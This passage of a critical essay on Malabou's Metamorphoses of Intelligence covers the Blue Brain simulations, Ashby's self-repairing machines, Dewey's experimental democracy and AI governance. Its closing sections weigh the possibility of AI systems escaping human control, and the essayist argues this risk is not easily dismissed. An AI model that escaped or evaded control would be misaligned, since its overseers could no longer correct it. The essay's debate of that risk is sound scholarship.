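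The changes depended on what the network had experienced. When the team replaced the patterns with random spikes at the same average rate, 25 percent fewer connections changed. In shorter runs that each used a single pattern, similar patterns produced similar changes. Synapses between neurons that tended to fire together were about three times as likely to change as others. This is very close to what Malabou means by saying that experience shapes a brain, and it is much better evidence for her view than TrueNorth, whose connections engineers fixed in advance. The result also came from software on conventional computers, which she thought synaptic chips were leaving behind.

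Ecker and colleagues also tested some of their predictions against an electron-microscope reconstruction of real cortex, which confirmed them. Frégnac and Laurent had asked for this kind of exchange between simulation and experiment in 2014.

| Model | Size | Short-term change | Long-term change | Growth or loss of connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 31,000 neurons | yes | no | no |
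| 2022 | pairs from a circuit of 163,271 | yes | yes | no |
| 2025 | 211,712 neurons | yes | yes | no |

The last column matters most for the comparison with Changeux, whose theory is about which synapses survive. In all three models the set of connections is fixed before the simulation starts, and a synapse with an efficacy of 0 is weak but still present. The real cortex of a two-week-old rat is still growing, and Markram and colleagues note that some of the patterns they found may change as its axons mature, but the simulated cortex stays the same age. So by 2025 the Blue Brain models had a form of learning but not epigenesis in the sense Malabou takes from Changeux.

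### "Mission accomplished"

The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming "most of the major obstacles" to the semi-automated reconstruction of mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains. The project had promised a reference model of the whole mouse brain, with detailed models for most regions and simplified ones for those scientists know less about.

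A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 1/1,400 of the 100 billion in Malabou's account. It is also unclear how much of a mouse brain the Blue Brain Project ever simulated. The project's closing summary lists simulating the whole mouse brain among the tasks for which the team had developed algorithms, but gives no results from such a simulation. The network in which Ecker and colleagues studied long-term plasticity had only about 0.3 percent as many neurons as a mouse brain.

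It was never fair to judge the Swiss project by whether it produced a conscious human brain by 2023, which it did not. It leaves behind about 300 papers and a large collection of data and software that others can use. In 2016, for instance, the Allen Institute for Brain Science used the project's tools to model 40 neurons from the visual cortex of mice. Two papers on an enlarged model of the rat's sensory cortex, with more than four million neurons, came out after the project had closed. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's structure, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its physiology. Since March 2025, a non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, has offered virtual laboratories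 in which researchers can build and run such models.

The team's mouse models combine average information about neurons and their connections, and the team says they are not "exact digital twins" of any particular brain. An average suits many purposes in neuroscience, but it leaves out the differences between individual brains, which Malabou attributed to plasticity in her first book. A simulated brain could develop its own history only if it ran for a long time with synapses that change, and the longest run Ecker and colleagues describe lasted ten simulated minutes.

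## The question "What should we do with their blue brain?"

The French subtitle, *Que faire de leur cerveau bleu ?*, reworks the title of the 2004 book, *Que faire de notre cerveau ?* ("What should we do with our brain?"), changing "our brain" to "their blue brain". The opening words, *Que faire*, sound political in French. A review in the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid pointed out that they recall Lenin's question "What is to be done?"

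In 2004 "we" meant everyone, since everyone has a brain that experience shapes. In the new question "we" still have to act, but on something that belongs to "them". Malabou does not say who they are. The obvious candidates are Markram's team in Lausanne and companies such as IBM, whose Blue Gene computer gave the Blue Brain Project its name. Fournier (2018), in *Intelligence, Still Artificial*, instead reads the pronoun as a sign that Malabou is keeping her distance from the issues AI raises to concentrate on philosophy. That reading is hard to reconcile with the French preface, where she treats the pronoun as a problem in its own right and asks whether the change from "our" to "their" merely records a dispossession, or leads to a new hybrid of living being and machine whose identity is neither "ours" nor "theirs".

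This passage is missing from the English preface, and the English subtitle is *From IQ Measurement to Artificial Brains*. The 2021 French edition also has a new subtitle, *Du QI à l'IA* ("From IQ to AI"), according to Sahd's article *Catherine Malabou* (2025) in the Brazilian journal *Argumentos*. Readers of the English edition therefore first meet the question at the end of the second chapter, where it looks more like an outburst than a problem the book was written to solve.

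### "The Blues"

Malabou titles her pages on the film *Her* "The Blues". At the end, the operating system, Samantha, leaves Theodore, the man who loves it, and admits to many other affairs during their relationship. Malabou compares herself, left alone with her own stupidity, to Theodore. After her account of Blue Brain, she describes herself as "at a loss" and afraid of sliding into hostility to technology. She then asks what we should do with their blue brain, "without hoping for an answer". The pronouns in her question fit the comparison with Theodore, who had thought Samantha was his alone.

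Malabou opens the third chapter by imagining the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu rebuking her for being so naive as to think that plasticity opened the door to freedom. Bourdieu held that a society trains people's bodies and minds into habits, which then maintain its order without the need for commands. Malabou's own example comes from 2004, the year of her first book on the brain, when the head of the French television company TF1 described what it sold to advertisers as "human-brain free time".

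If Bourdieu is right, the brain was never simply "ours", even before attempts to build a synthetic one. That weakens the fear that engineers will take it from us, since we never fully had it. But it also weakens Malabou's earlier politics, in which plasticity gave people grounds to resist. She now calls plasticity an ideological norm as well as a resource. Sahd observes that it has become ambiguous in this book. It no longer protects against ideology, and her hope of emancipation is now a wager on the future. This seems correct, because if a free person, an obedient consumer and a computer chip can all be plastic, plasticity can't be used to identify which of them is free. Malabou needs another way to make that distinction, and she looks for it in the idea of automatism.

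### Machines that interrupt themselves

Malabou uses "automatism" to mean both involuntary, mechanical repetition and movement that starts from itself, the sense of the Greek *automatos*. She connects these meanings through the American philosopher John Dewey, for whom intelligence is itself the habit of solving problems, and becomes active when other habits fail.

Suppose someone drives to work by the same route every day and one morning finds the bridge closed. The driver has to notice the difficulty, work out what it is, think of another route, consider where it would lead, and try it. These are roughly Dewey's five steps of inquiry. If the new route works, it soon becomes a habit too. The driver remains habitual throughout, but one habit has interrupted another. Malabou calls this playing one meaning of automatism against the other.

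Malabou relies on a 2016 essay by the historian David Bates, *Automaticity, Plasticity, and the Deviant Origins of Artificial Intelligence*, to extend the idea to machines. Bates found that some founders of computing were closely interested in brain injury. Neurologists had seen patients recover abilities after losing brain tissue. One of them, Alexander Luria, thought this happened because the remaining tissue reorganised, not because the lost tissue grew back. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, looked for a machine that could do something similar. He reasoned that when a machine breaks, its organisation changes, and this gives it "fresh chances of moving to a new equilibrium", or of breaking again.

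A made-up machine makes the reasoning easier to follow. It has a needle at position *x*, which must stay between −10 and 10, and at every step it multiplies the position by a number *a*:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t)$$

The needle starts at 1. Whenever it leaves the permitted range, a fuse blows, which returns the needle to 1 and switches *a* to another value at random.

| Value of *a* | Positions of the needle | Result |
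|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | out of range, fuse blows |
| −3 | 1, −3, 9, −27 | out of range, fuse blows |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | settles towards 0 |

If someone now pushes the needle to 8, it moves back through 4, 2 and 1. The machine went on breaking until it reached a value that worked, 0.5, and kept it. Nobody set that value in advance. A machine that always used 2 would fail the same way every time.

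The example also shows that a breakdown is useful only if the machine has a way to change its own organisation and a standard for when to stop changing it. Here the designer supplied both. Most machines just stop when they break, and Ashby acknowledged that machines able to modify their organisation were rare.

Malabou also quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, but her English text garbles the line so that he expects a machine to be both infallible and intelligent. *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning*, published in e-flux, quotes him as saying, "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Only this version supports Malabou's argument that a machine has to be able to go wrong before it can do anything new.

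She concludes that brain and computer have a "structural identity". In 2004 she had used recovery after a stroke as an example of the brain's plasticity, and now it turns out that engineers wanted to copy it. She sets this against the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who held that no mechanism can repair itself. Ashby's reasoning is a good reply to Canguilhem, but it is far from showing structural identity. The needle machine and an injured brain have almost nothing in common except that both find a new balance after a disturbance.

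Bates is more cautious than Malabou. He qualifies his claim that a computer can rigorously model the plastic brain with "it is thought", but she comments, "There's no denying it." In the sentence she takes as his conclusion, he writes that digital brains will reveal genuine plasticity "only when they rediscover the power of interrupting their own automaticity", which implies that they lack this power now. Malabou treats his condition as already met when she writes that the power is "inscribed within automatism".

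Bates uses "digital brains" to mean brains that computers model and simulate, and that people's digital devices increasingly shape. His sentence is therefore at least partly about human beings, who may also need to recover the power to interrupt themselves. This reading fits his other work. Bates (2014) announced a lecture on how human freedom and intelligence arise from the automaticity that technology imposes, and *An Artificial History of Natural Intelligence* argues that humans know themselves by knowing their machines.

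IBM's TrueNorth chip does not meet his condition. Malabou notes that it keeps working when some of its cores fail, but it does so because the others continue to run. Its engineers set the connections beforehand, so the chip cannot reorganise them.

In *Catherine Malabou, Métamorphoses de l'intelligence. Que faire de leur cerveau bleu ?*, a review for the Quebec journal *Philosophiques*, Bricka (2018) objects that Malabou's comparison is too simple. Software can learn and reprogram itself, Bricka argues, but the hardware it runs on stays inert and does not interact with its surroundings. Bricka thinks Malabou should have discussed the *Umwelt*, a biological term for the world as a particular organism perceives it and acts in it, and asked whether data could serve as a computer's *Umwelt*.

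Malabou partly answers Bricka's objection. The memristors in her postscript change physically with use, so hardware need not be inert. She also writes that machines will be capable of having an environment, which she describes with two terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In assimilation, an organism fits new things into patterns of action it already has, and in accommodation, it adjusts those patterns when new things do not fit. But she only asserts that machines will do both. She does not explain what would make something an environment for a machine, so Bricka's objection stands on this point. An animal must stay within certain limits to survive, whereas the needle's limits matter only to the person who set them.

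### Experimental democracy

Even if a machine could do everything Malabou hopes for, people would still have to decide what to do with it. Her practical answer also starts from Dewey, who thought people exercise intelligence together. He called for an "experimental democracy", in which citizens treat a common problem much as the driver treats the closed bridge, but pool their points of view first. This depends on communication, beginning in the local community, and on schools. Dewey thought that when all pupils do the same task at the same time, they learn to compete, and the weaker ones come to accept that they are inferior. He wanted a school to be a small cooperative community instead, where pupils observe the world around them, document what they find, and discuss it before reaching a judgement.

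She then applies this to the internet. The philosopher Pierre Lévy argues that the goal of information technology should no longer be artificial intelligence but "collective intelligence", the pooling of people's different skills and imagination. Online courses open to everyone should be a strong example, but she admits that they often add to inequality, and worries that they encourage universities to rely on temporary teachers. She also cites the philosopher Jacques Rancière, who warns that the collective intelligence a system of domination produces is only the intelligence of that system.

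Rancière's warning is the most serious difficulty for Malabou's proposal, and she calls it a "tension" without resolving it. Experimental democracy describes how people should deliberate, but not how they could get a say in a laboratory or company that does not have to listen to them. The neuroscientists' letter of 2014 would have been a good test, but she does not return to it here.

The third chapter ends with the colour in the subtitle. In a lecture at the Collège de France in December 2012, the composer Jérôme Ducros attacked atonal music, and scientists there who supported him appealed to the way the brain works. Malabou answers that the brain is not "made" for tonal music or for figurative painting. She writes that philosophy can warn people against giving the colour blue a "neuronal meaning", even if it cannot settle what to do with "their" Blue Brain. Knowing how neurons respond to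 a colour, a chord or a picture does not establish what it means or whether it is good. This is a sensible warning against some uses of neuroscience, but it does not answer the question in the subtitle.

She comes closer to an answer in the first sentence of the conclusion: "In the end, intelligence is not ours, and it's not theirs either." She reasons that intelligence is not a thing and exists only in its transformations, so nobody can own it. This matches the hybrid identity of the French preface, and Sahd draws out the idea that intelligence develops between brains, between machines, and between brains and machines. But her answer is about intelligence, while her question was about a blue brain. People can own machines even if nobody can own intelligence, and someone decides what a supercomputer in Lausanne will simulate and who may use the results.

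Malabou's book separates intelligence first from the genes and then from biology altogether. Bricka sees a paradox in this, because the machine then captures intelligence again, and nothing measures and determines things better than a computer. Malabou partly concedes the point when she writes that nothing stops us from thinking that the coming age of automatic intelligence will be a barely disguised version of the age of IQ tests and eugenics. Bricka adds that Malabou goes no further, which is true of the French edition, but she does go further in the postscript of April 2018.

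### Losing control "intelligently"

In autumn 2017 Malabou took part in public forums on AI in France, and she writes in the postscript that she had underestimated how frightened people were. They wanted to know whether machines would make their own decisions, escape control and replace humans. She replies that these are the wrong questions.

She reasons partly from the speed of artificial brains, which she says makes them different in nature, not degree, from biological ones. She infers that humans and machines are not really rivals. The argument is weak, because greater speed is clearly a difference of degree. She adds that algorithms can also be creative, citing AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, but this makes machines more like people. Things that differ in nature can also compete, as cars did with horses when they replaced them on the roads.

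Her other argument is political, and much better. She thinks the danger lies with the people who control the machines. Elon Musk, for instance, warns of catastrophe while being one of AI's most powerful promoters. She also examines Mark Zuckerberg's use of "we" in a 2017 text about building a global community with the help of AI. The word alternates between Facebook's owners and its users while appearing to include everyone, and the owners set rules that are not open to debate. The pronouns in the subtitle finally refer to someone here, since "they" are the companies, which speak as if their machines were "ours".

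Fournier, who reviewed the French edition, regretted that Malabou seemed to believe too easily in the promises of AI, which serve a neoliberal demand for performance and raise ethical questions about medicine and personal data. Malabou answers some of this criticism in the postscript, where she asks who profits, but she remains credulous about the technology itself. She describes the creativity of machines as "boundless", much as she had earlier credited TrueNorth with a plasticity it did not have.

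Malabou proposes "to lose control of intelligence intelligently". She wants the people who now hold power over AI to give it up and share decisions in a "collective, horizontal form of governance". The phrase is a little misleading, since the public would gain the control that companies gave up. She dismisses the other way of losing control, in which machines break free of humans, as science fiction that "makes no sense if one thinks about it". She wants law to support shared governance. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted recommendations on robotics, including a European agency and a code of conduct for engineers. Malabou welcomes them but wants citizens to take part directly, and to discuss taxation, employment and a universal income as well.

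Malabou gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility that machines escape control. Musk's warnings could be true even if he profits from them. Her own theory also gives grounds for concern. She holds that a machine becomes intelligent when it can interrupt its routine and do something unexpected, and in the postscript she describes networks that produce their own rules instead of following a program. Such machines would be harder to control, whoever owned them. A democratic assembly could set a machine's goals and still fail to foresee what it would do.

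In the new preface of 2021, by Sahd's account, she repeats that the danger lies in humans and calls for the democratic construction of collective intelligence. In 2018 she had recommended horizontal government as the alternative to the power of the technology companies, but her 2022 book on anarchism, *Au voleur !*, points to another weakness in that proposal. Sahd reports that she describes a "de facto" anarchism there, which includes "cyber-anarchism" and "market anarchism" and condemns society to a "horizontality of abandonment". She thus acknowledges that people can also be left to fend for themselves when nobody is in charge.
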